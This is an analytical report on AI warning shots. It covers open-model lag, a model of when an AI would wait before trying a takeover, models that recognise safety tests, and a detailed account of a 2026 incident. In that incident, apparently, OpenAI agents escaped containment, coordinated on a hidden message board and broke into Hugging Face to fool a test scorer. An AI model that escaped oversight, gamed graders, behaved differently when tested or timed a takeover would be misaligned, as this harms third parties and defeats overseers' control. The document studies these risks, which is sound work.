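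So the open model that could spread was a large one, and the models small enough for cheap devices could not yet spread. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, project that this gap will close by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate. Other evidence points the same way. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models which fit on a consumer's graphics card match the best models from at most a year earlier.

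Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, criticized the experiment because the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, the programs had instructions to spread, and the target machines required no password. He argued that it "was engineered to succeed" and still did not support the headline. He is right that nobody has shown a small model spreading by itself through real devices. His point about passwords is weaker, because many cheap devices are insecure. His point about instructions matters only for accidents, since a criminal would give the programs such instructions deliberately.

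Anthropic expects such a worm to spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days, but to be hard to remove because it has no central point to shut off. If it started on one device and the number doubled every three days, it would be on about 10 devices after ten days, which is about how long Anthropic's investigation of the 2025 espionage campaign took. It would be on about 1,000 after thirty days and about a million after sixty. The best time to stop it is the first month, when hardly anyone has a reason to look for it. If it frightens people only when it reaches hundreds of thousands of devices, defenders will have to clean them up one household at a time. This is close to what the commenter feared, though a worm that has to run on TV boxes would be much less capable than the models that alarmed people in 2026.

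### How far behind are open models?

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend on who measures and what they measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on a general index on December 3, 2026. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grows each day until the next strong open release. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026.

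Cyber ability matters more for a break-in, and estimates of the lag there are longer. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached that figure for GLM-5.3. AISI had put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, and the open models it tested in 2025 six to ten months behind. But the American government's testers at CAISI, in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found a shorter lag on cyber tasks, at about four months, than the six months they found overall.

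Public tests may also overstate open models' abilities. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged four to six months behind when the questions were public, but eight to ten months behind when they were private. This is probably partly because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. However, AISI thought it had slightly underestimated open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

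The lag supports one of the better objections to the escape argument. If closed models reach each dangerous ability first, a closed model will probably cause the first incident that depends on that ability, and its provider will have a chance to stop it. An unreleased OpenAI model was indeed mainly responsible for the first big incident, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Companies also have private models ahead of anything they sell, so an accident inside a laboratory gives more warning than the published lags suggest.

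But the objection is stronger for accidents than for crimes. A criminal wants the most capable model that will cooperate, and the best closed models often refuse. If safeguards stop the leading model from helping criminals while a model six months behind helps anyone who asks, the weaker model may do serious damage first. The lag would then have given defenders time to prepare, but the alarm would not have come from a closed model.

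Defenders used that time in 2026. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, to selected partners. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 arrived with similar abilities about five months later. But repairs can also help attackers. Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

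A weak open agent might also give an early warning. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers tests in which GLM-5.3 also violated its instructions. An agent that does this outside a test could easily cause a small accident. At least one incident of roughly this kind has already happened. Researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba said in December 2025 that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Zvi's argument for building agents early depends on incidents like this, but probably few governments would notice them, since unauthorized cryptocurrency mining is also a common crime.

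### The time governments have

The lag also gives governments a deadline. Suppose that a closed model causes an incident, that open models match the ability behind it L months later, and that rules on releasing such models take effect T months after the incident. The unprotected period is then

U = T − L,

or zero if the rules come first.

For L, this section uses three months for general ability, which is close to Raschka's 93 days, and six and a half months for cyber ability. For T, it assumes six months for a government acting quickly and 24 months for ordinary legislation.

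| Lag | L | U if T = 6 months | U if T = 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability (Raschka) | 3 months | 3 months | 21 months |
| Cyber ability (Barry) | 6.5 months | none | 17.5 months |

The length of the lag matters mainly if governments act quickly, because it then determines whether they act before open models catch up. If governments take two years, open models will have caught up long before, whichever estimate of the lag is right.

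A government can act in much less than six months when it uses powers it already has. The US order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 came three days after the model's release. But that order worked because Anthropic ran the model. To control an open model, a government has to act before the developer publishes the weights, and the developers of the leading open models in 2026 were Chinese, so an American order could not directly bind them.

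The formula also understates the danger of adopting rules late. It measures how long developers can freely publish a dangerous model, but if one comes out in the first week, people will still have copies after the rules take effect. A government that is one month late may end up little better off than one that is a year late.

### The case for open models

The incident that alarmed others also gives defenders of open models a strong example. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with rented American models, which meant feeding them large amounts of real attack code. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's complaint that the providers' safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker" and so blocked the work. The company noted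 that the attacking agents were not bound by any usage policy. It then ran the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open model.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, argued in a statement quoted by Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* that no single company working in secret will solve AI safety, and that it requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so he had reason to say this anyway, but the incident supports his argument. Providers could instead give trusted defenders models with fewer restrictions. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face hack* objects that only a few hundred approved organizations have access to the most capable American cyber models, and that no list can anticipate who will be attacked next. OpenAI invited Hugging Face into one of its private programs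 only after the attack.

Open models can run without a provider, which makes them dangerous but also gives them other advantages. Nobody can withdraw them, so a hospital or a security team that depends on one will not lose it overnight, as Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5. Confidential data can stay on the user's own computers. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) mentions East African farmers who use a small model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava plants where there is no signal, so a model that needs a provider would be of no use to them.

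OpenAI interpreted the incident differently, warning in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that many other models, including open ones, "will soon reach comparable capabilities". OpenAI has a commercial interest in what it says about open models, but the independent estimates of how far they lag make the warning plausible. If open models stay six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, they will match the agents of July 2026 in January or February 2027, or somewhat later because the main model in the incident was more capable than those on sale. If an open model behaved the same way, its developer could not quarantine the weights as OpenAI could.

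Delangue and OpenAI can both be right, because Hugging Face did not need a model as strong as the one that attacked it. GLM-5.2 was good enough to analyze the attack, though it was about four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. The incident is a good reason for defenders to have some capable model without a provider's restrictions, and they already have several that nobody can take away. It is a much weaker reason to publish the weights of each new model as soon as it is ready.

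## Will a survivable disaster come before an unsurvivable one?

If AI disasters are like other disasters, a survivable one will probably come first, because small disasters are far more common than huge ones. That reasoning fails for an AI that can plan well enough to behave until it is strong enough to win. The answer depends on how many serious failures would come from AIs of that kind, which nobody has measured.

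### Large enough to frighten, small enough to survive

The fire alarm argument works only if the first AI disaster large enough to make governments act is also small enough for humanity to recover from. An incident that a provider stops quickly may be too small to make governments act.

The amount of damage an incident does is a poor guide to how much it will frighten people. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a LessWrong post from 2026, compares two cyberattacks that did not involve AI agents. In 2015, attackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little lasting impression outside the security community. In 2021, criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. They did no physical damage and never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped pumping, drivers lined up to panic-buy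 gasoline, and the White House got involved. An AI agent could likewise do something technically remarkable and still fall below A because it didn't disrupt anyone's daily life.

A can also rise over time. If people read every few months about an AI escaping its test environment, the next escape has to be worse to get the same attention. And some disasters between A and C might come too late to help. The same LessWrong post gives the example of a severe pandemic that keeps governments fully occupied while AI companies carry on almost as before.

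### How wide is the gap?

In *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* (March 2020), Daniel Kokotajlo asked other researchers what a warning might look like. He gave the example of an AI about as clever as a very clever politician. It escapes and tries to take over the world, but gets only as far as North Korea before people stop it.

He thought such scenarios were not very plausible, because there is only a narrow range of ability between an AI too stupid to do anything frightening and one "too smart to fail at takeover if it tried". He also thought an AI within this range would probably realize it was there and wait. The most plausible case he could think of was an AI that had little to gain from waiting and gambled on a 1% chance of success. He put the chance of something like this happening at about 5%.

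In the LessWrong thread under his question, another participant expected many failures of a more ordinary kind, such as AI employees embezzling money, AI assistants threatening their users, and AI soldiers deserting. The participant thought these incidents would convince most people there was a serious problem and radically change opinion among AI researchers, even if no AI ever took over a country. The participant also asked whether Kokotajlo's narrow range exists for humans, since many people are able to commit a massacre but almost none of them could conquer the world.

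Much of this disagreement came from Kokotajlo's definition of a warning shot as an event that changes the minds of more than half of the relevant skeptics. The other participant pointed out that even COVID-19 would probably fail that test for pandemics. Kokotajlo agreed that lesser warnings were much more likely, and that a series of small incidents could persuade people as well as one large one. He still thought a skeptic would dismiss an embezzling AI as an isolated case.

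So an AI that can take over a country is close to being able to take over the world, while one that can kill many people is still far from being able to kill everyone. Which gap matters depends on what the alarm has to achieve. A bad cyberattack might be enough to produce a law on AI agents, but the limits on training that the 2023 commenter hoped for might require something closer to the conquest of North Korea.

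### An AI that waits

An AI would have a reason to wait if it had a goal that people would object to, understood that they would shut it down or retrain it after a failed attempt, and expected its chances to improve. Suppose it would succeed with probability p₁ if it tried today and p₂ if it tried later, and that s is the chance that it is still running, with the same goal, when the later opportunity comes. If a failed attempt costs it everything, it does better to wait whenever

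s × p₂ > p₁.

An AI with a 1% chance of succeeding today and a 50% chance later should wait unless its chance of surviving until then is below 2%. Kokotajlo therefore expected few clumsy attempts from an AI that understood its position.

The same inequality also shows when an AI would not wait. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives three reasons why the old assumption of no warning now looks weaker. Companies keep changing their models, models are very good at some things and poor at others, and progress may be slow enough for many imperfect AIs to exist before a decisive one. Frequent changes to models lower s, the chance that an AI lasts until a later attempt with its goals intact. If an AI has a 20% chance of success today and a 60% chance next year, but s is only 25%, waiting gives it a 0.25 × 0.60 = 15% chance, so it should try now. It would probably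 fail where people could see it. This argument is weaker if the AI expects its successors to share its goals, because it can then leave the attempt to them.

The second reason makes mistakes more likely. To wait for the right moment, an AI has to judge its own strength, and a model that writes excellent attack code may misjudge whether it can keep control of a data center afterwards.

Other participants in the 2020 thread described AIs that would defeat themselves. One might try to take over the world without realizing that unplugging its computer would stop it. Another might care only about getting its own computer case damaged within the next hour, so it might hack a nuclear weapon and aim it at itself, which would be terrible but survivable. These examples are fanciful, but they show that an AI can be dangerous without planning far ahead.

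The participant who expected embezzling AIs also described how the warnings could stop. Developers fix the failures they can see. If they gradually remove all of these, the only failures left will come from AIs that wait, and the earlier incidents will have served as a warning only if people generalized far enough from them. This seems to be the strongest version of the waiting argument, because it accepts that ordinary failures come first. It implies that warnings come early and become rarer as the danger grows.

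Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a similar position in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answer the title's question with "Maybe". They argue that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, would not act so clumsily that people had time to shut it down, so a disaster that served as a warning would almost have to come from a much weaker AI. They also doubt that harm grows in step with ability, since a primate a tenth of the way to being human does not get a tenth of the way to the moon. AIs may likewise do nothing unmistakably alarming while they are still too weak to be dangerous.

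The comparison works for takeover, where getting part of the way may have no visible effect. It works less well for cyberattacks, since an agent that can break into one company has already done some harm, and a better agent can break into more. Yudkowsky and Soares do not deny that a survivable disaster may come first. Their main objections are that it would differ in kind from the disaster they fear, and that people would probably respond badly.

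### The first to try

The highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value, a problem economists call the winner's curse. A LessWrong commenter applied the idea to AI, arguing that if many AIs might attempt a takeover, the first to try will tend to be the one that most overrates its chances, so it will probably fail.

Suppose that 100 different AIs each have a 10% chance of succeeding, and that each will try if it believes its chance is at least 50%. Their estimates are right on average, but vary with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. An AI then has to overestimate by two standard deviations before it tries, which has a probability of about 2.3%. The chance that at least one of the 100 does so is

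1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90,

and whichever one tries will still fail nine times out of ten. With ten AIs instead of 100, the chance that any of them tries falls to about 0.21.

The number of AIs that differ enough to count separately is probably closer to ten than to 100. Only a few companies make the strongest models. Copies of one model make the same mistakes, so a million copies are only slightly more likely than one to make an overconfident attempt.

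A reply to the commenter pointed out that AI companies are also trying to prevent such attempts. If they stop the weak ones, the first attempt to get past them will come from a more capable AI and is more likely to succeed. The blocked attempts would still warn the company, but they would probably be too small to alarm a government.

### A simple model

Suppose that the sizes of AI disasters follow a power law, as the death tolls of wars roughly do. Among disasters larger than A, the share that are also larger than some size x is then (A/x)ᵃ, where the exponent a determines how quickly large disasters become rare. The chance that the first disaster above A is below C is therefore

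P = 1 − (A/C)ᵃ.

If A, the number of deaths that would alarm governments, is 800, and C is the death of all 8 billion people, then A/C is 10⁻⁷. With a = 0.5, (A/C)ᵃ is about 0.0003, so P is about 0.9997. On these assumptions, there would be about 3,000 alarming disasters for each unsurvivable one.

The result depends on how much it takes to alarm governments and on the exponent:

| Deaths needed to alarm governments | P if a = 0.5 | P if a = 0.2 |
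|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.9997 | 0.96 |
| 8 million | 0.97 | 0.75 |

Even the least favorable of these figures gives three chances in four that the alarm comes first. But the model treats every disaster as a draw from the same distribution, and an AI that waits does not fit this, since it causes no disaster at all until it can cause one larger than C. Let q be the fraction of serious failures, meaning those above A, that come from AIs of this kind. The formula becomes

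P = (1 − q) × (1 − (A/C)ᵃ),

which is roughly 1 − q when the second factor is close to 1. If one serious failure in ten comes from an AI that waited, P falls from 0.9997 to about 0.90. If half of them do, it is about 0.50. Better data on the exponent would hardly change either figure.

Data on past disasters are of little help in estimating q. The timing of an earthquake doesn't depend on whether it could destroy a whole country, and although an army may wait for the right moment, no army has been able to defeat everyone else at once. The record of AI failures is also of little help. In 2023, q was zero, because no agent could have won however long it waited. The record might look much the same whether q has stayed at zero since then or risen a great deal. If q rises as AIs improve, the sooner an alarming disaster comes, the more likely it is to be survivable.

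### Failures that tests no longer show

A safety test can reveal that an AI is dangerous without anyone getting hurt. But tests can provide early warnings only if models behave in them as they would elsewhere, and models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that some are weakening faster than UK AISI anticipated. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro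 can also recognize tests.

Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The results come from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

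*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference to its score, but telling it what the test was for significantly raised or lowered the score, depending on whether the explanation was correct. The two results are compatible if an agent's behavior depends on whether it knows what the testers are looking for, because peralice's extra line revealed that.

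A model that suspects a test can also misbehave more openly. During an AISI cyber test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test by getting malicious code into software. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Newer models have behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause is better training or the models' awareness of being in a test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

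These experiments show that at least one recent model can behave better when it knows what its testers are measuring, which is one of the skills an AI waiting to take over would need. They also make a clean test result less reassuring. If models behave well in tests but worse elsewhere, people will discover more of their failures in real use, where the damage is greater. The experiments do not show that q is high, because none of them found a model holding back until it could take over.

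### Forecasts of a warning

Between 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). It asked which events would most change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) turns the answers into 75 questions, two of which define a warning shot.

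One question is whether, by 2050, developers will have to spend more than $5 million trying to disable an AI that has sought power, for instance by hacking or spreading copies of itself. The other is whether, by 2030, AI systems will take away basic freedoms from a substantial part of a country's population. Freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year or preventing 5% of adult citizens from voting in a national election would count.

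The second event would probably be above A almost anywhere. The first could fall well below A, since $5 million is a small sum for a large AI company. The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face might have qualified as the first event if stopping the agents had cost enough.

Published odds for these events are poor evidence. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, the power-seeking question stood at 66% in May 2025 (*Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*) and the question about freedoms stood at 34% that December (*Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*). Only a handful of people had traded on either question, and both figures predate the incidents of 2026.

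Will Aldred, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* summary, noticed that the experts considered extinction more than twice as likely with a warning shot as without one. A warning shot could help prevent extinction and still raise their estimates, because it is also evidence that AI is dangerous. Similarly, someone who hears a smoke alarm should think it more likely that the house will burn down, even though the alarm makes it easier to put the fire out.

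In reply, the Forecasting Research Institute pointed to a second study, with 22 participants, which it describes in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. That study asked about a series of escalating disasters that killed many people or did great damage. The participants who were most worried about AI said such a series would lower their estimate of the final risk, mostly because they expected people to react. Both samples are tiny, but they suggest worried experts think deadly, obvious disasters are more likely to prompt a reaction than a quiet loss of control.

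### If takeover is close

Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, thinks there may be little time left for any warning. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people could no longer stop them, which would be above C even if most people survived. He called the risk "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview that month (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

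Christiano expects warning signs before the danger arrives. He told the Toronto audience that the world had already seen roughly what one might expect to see shortly before something really bad happened. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, describes his scenario as the Hugging Face incident "on steroids", in which a company's own agents take control of the company and then copy themselves outside it. The agents would gain control of the means to shut them down early in that takeover.

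His figures make it possible to estimate how often survivable disasters would have to happen for one to come first. Suppose disasters between A and C happen at a steady rate of λ a year and takeovers at a steady rate of μ a year. The chance that a survivable disaster comes first is then λ/(λ + μ). A 10% risk of takeover over one year corresponds to μ ≈ 0.105, and even odds over three years to μ ≈ 0.231.

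| Alarming but survivable disasters | Chance one comes first, if takeover risk is 10% in a year | Chance one comes first, if takeover risk is 50% in three years |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| One every five years | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| One every ten years | 0.49 | 0.30 |

Both rates are very likely to change as AI improves, and the table assumes that a takeover gives no alarm of its own. Still, someone who accepts Christiano's estimates can be confident of an alarm only if they also expect frightening disasters about once a year.

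Even if a survivable disaster comes first, governments may not have time to act on it. If legislation takes two years to take effect, the probability of a takeover before then is about 19% at the lower of Christiano's rates and 37% at the higher one.

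## Was the 2026 OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face such an alarm?

The break-in at Hugging Face was a warning shot, since it was dangerous, did limited harm and pointed to something worse. Whether it was also a fire alarm depends on how governments responded. It was a discouraging test of the stop button, because OpenAI could have halted its agents at any time but did not understand what they were doing, and began to stop them only six days after the attack ended.

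### Two months of missed signs

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was training research models it did not intend to release. Agents running on these models did their tasks on isolated virtual computers. OpenAI meant many of the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another.

According to OpenAI's technical report, what became a message board began on May 12, when an agent that was missing a file left a note in an internal service that many agents shared. The note asked any agent with the file to upload it. Other agents found notes like this the next day and added their own. By May 26, agents had also got onto the internet. An internal team noticed the messages and some of the internet access at about that time, but the agents carried on.

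On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. On-call staff investigated and found that the agents were using the shared service as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. They advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

A week later, the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. Responders then discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, which also erased the message board. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on July 7. Minutes after midnight, agents were on the internet again, and before the end of July 8 they had a new message board. Erasing the old board had not removed the agents' habit of using one, because OpenAI had trained the main model involved during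 the weeks when agents were using the old board.

OpenAI says that in early July its incident leaders did not know the message board existed or understand why the communication mattered. This differs from the smoke-filled room experiment, in which everyone could see the smoke. At OpenAI, one team had seen the messages in May and the on-call staff had seen them in June, but nobody had connected these sightings. Fear of losing customers does not explain the failure either, since stopping an internal test would not have cut off any customers.

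### The break-in

On July 10, an agent found 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users exposed online and posted them on the message board. The next day, agents used exposed credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break in. In less than 13 hours, they went from running commands on a single worker process to having administrator access to several groups of machines. By July 13, they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, copied four private code repositories, and taken passwords, keys and a limited amount of internal data. They had also misused an account at another company and a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service.

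The usual figures for the size of the attack come from Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He testified that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Roughly 1,200 of them joined the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in.

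In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR's own investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) put the number of agents launched higher than Painter does, in the tens of thousands across several models. By Painter's figures, 7% of the agents attacked Hugging Face, and by the investigators' figures the share was smaller. But among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. The board probably drew agents into the attack, although it also attracted agents that were already looking for ways to cheat.

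Most of the attack then ended without anyone at OpenAI deciding to end it. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, a large fraction of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time, at about 01:30 UTC on July 12. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

### Finding out whose agents they were

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

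At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert, about different agents running on a different model in a separate test. These agents had found keys left behind by the earlier ones and were using them to take control of a group of OpenAI's own computers. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym tests at 17:37.

While investigating that intrusion, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside company. It contacted Hugging Face on July 20 and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

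The two companies traced the attack to OpenAI four days after Hugging Face's announcement by comparing what each had found. Hugging Face might have traced it alone, since it had the server name. But OpenAI's search began with an alert about other agents, and without that alert, tracing the attack would probably have taken longer.

Staff began stopping the tests about 11.7 days after the agents returned to the internet on July 8. The steps after the July 19 alert took only five and a half hours of that time. Staff had already noticed the agents' behavior in May, on June 27 and on July 5, but OpenAI took longer to recognize that it was dangerous than to do everything else combined.

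### Why the agents did it

In each ExploitGym task, an agent gets software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof that it succeeded. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to look for a way around the task. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

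Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Early accounts, such as a letter to OpenAI from Rep. Casar's office, had described the attack as a search for the test's answers.

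OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check. The agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone, and days of hacking did not improve their scores.

Many agents recognized that the attack went beyond their task. One decided it should not harm an outside company and paused, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

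The agents were trying to pass a test and acted where other people could discover them, unlike an AI that waits until it is strong enough to take over. The incident was one of the ordinary failures that optimists in the 2020 debate expected to come first. We can infer little from it about how many later failures might come from AIs that wait.

### What OpenAI did afterwards

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it made extensive use of its control over the models. On July 20 it blocked ExploitGym from running. By July 23 it had reported shutting down every job that used the main model's family and had locked away the weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. It still found another version from the same family, which it shut down on July 29. The episode shows that a company that controls all copies of a model may still need days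 to find them.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards models for successful behavior, on its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

Under a new rule, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The new rule makes pausing the default, which is probably the most useful change for the stop button. If a system notifies staff within 30 minutes, as OpenAI intends, and they take another 30 to decide, the response takes an hour, whereas the agents needed many hours to extend their access at Hugging Face.

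The rule helps only if the monitoring detects the danger. OpenAI says its current system, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this incident, so their success on the same incident is weak evidence that they would catch a different one.

### Compared with the 2023 scenario

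Parts of the 2026 incident closely match the scenario in the 2023 comment.

| | The 2023 scenario | The 2026 incident |
|---|---|---|
| Whose agent | A hobbyist's, on a rented model | OpenAI's own, mainly on an unreleased model |
| How it gained strength | It obtained API keys and started copies of itself | Agents recruited others that OpenAI had launched |
| Who held the stop button | OpenAI | OpenAI |
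| What ended the attack | OpenAI's ban | Most agents stopped for unknown reasons, and Hugging Face locked out the rest |
| Harm | A serious disaster that almost everyone survives | Stolen data and credentials, with no reported deaths |

The commenter was right that one company could stop the agents. When OpenAI finally acted, it could shut down the tests, the training and the weights, and the agents had not moved the model beyond its reach.

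But the commenter also assumed that OpenAI would notice a frightening agent and ban it. The harm stayed limited for other reasons: the agents were looking for information about a test, many stopped by themselves, and Hugging Face defended its own systems. If the agents had tried to destroy data, they would have had more than enough time before OpenAI acted.

The scenario also put the danger in the wrong place, with a careless customer and a watchful company. OpenAI protected its products better than its own tests. It usually instructs agents to stay within bounds and has other systems check their requests and actions, but it left these protections out of the ExploitGym tests. In later experiments, the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT made the models less likely to break into infrastructure, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. A hobbyist's agent on a rented model might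 therefore have been less likely to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI would have had more chances to catch it.

Fewer people can also notice trouble when a company runs its own model internally. When a customer rents a model, the provider and the customer can each see part of what the agent does. Here OpenAI was both provider and operator, so if it misunderstood its agents, the next people who could notice were the agents' victims.

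### A warning or an advertisement?

OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reported that Nate Soares used the same phrase in July. So did Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models. Speaking of recent agent incidents, he told senators, "Next time, we may not be so lucky."

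Those who agree that the break-in was a warning disagree about what to do. OpenAI wants better monitoring and security, with slower progress "when needed". Hobbhahn wants independent evaluations throughout a model's development. Soares wants companies to stop making models smarter, which he thinks will probably require global cooperation. People who hear a fire bell already know to leave the building, but this warning had no agreed response, and governments could find a proposal to match almost any view they already held.

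Skeptics thought the incident was less alarming than it sounded, because the program was built to break into computers. Junade Ali, a cybersecurity expert quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*, described an offensive security agent with indirect internet access that escaped while trying to cheat on a test. Others pointed out that OpenAI had deliberately turned off safeguards.

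This objection is partly right. OpenAI's later experiments suggest that the missing safeguards made a large difference, so the incident is poor evidence about how its products behave for ordinary customers. But companies turn safeguards off to measure what their strongest models can do, and criminals can remove them from open models. OpenAI had asked the agents to attack targets inside the test, and many of the agents recognized that Hugging Face was outside it.

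John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, noted that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and that its investors take stories about dangerous models as a sign that the models are powerful. He also thought that the abilities on display would help defenders as well as attackers.

OpenAI does have this incentive, and it may influence how the company describes its models, but it is not a reason to dismiss the incident. Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI knew of its own involvement, and outside researchers examined the agents' messages. A company seeking flattering publicity would also have had little reason to reveal that its staff noticed the agents in June and let them continue.

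Descriptions of the incident can also make the agents sound too much like people. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described their message boards as the work of several AI "civilizations". According to Fortune (2026), critics objected that this drew attention away from OpenAI's responsibility. They had a point, because people decided on June 27 not to stop the test and on July 7 to restart it. But the incident can be both a management failure and a warning about AI, because other companies also have staff who misjudge alerts and agents that are becoming more capable.

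### How much outsiders could check

Wijk and colleagues provide the best independent evidence, but OpenAI set the limits of their investigation. It covered the agents' behavior from June 26 to July 13, and almost all the transcripts came from the last week. It did not cover how the behavior arose in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or how well OpenAI responded. OpenAI could also remove confidential information, although the investigators said they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions.

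There is independent evidence about why the agents attacked, but only OpenAI's account of why nobody stopped them. Fortune quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way.

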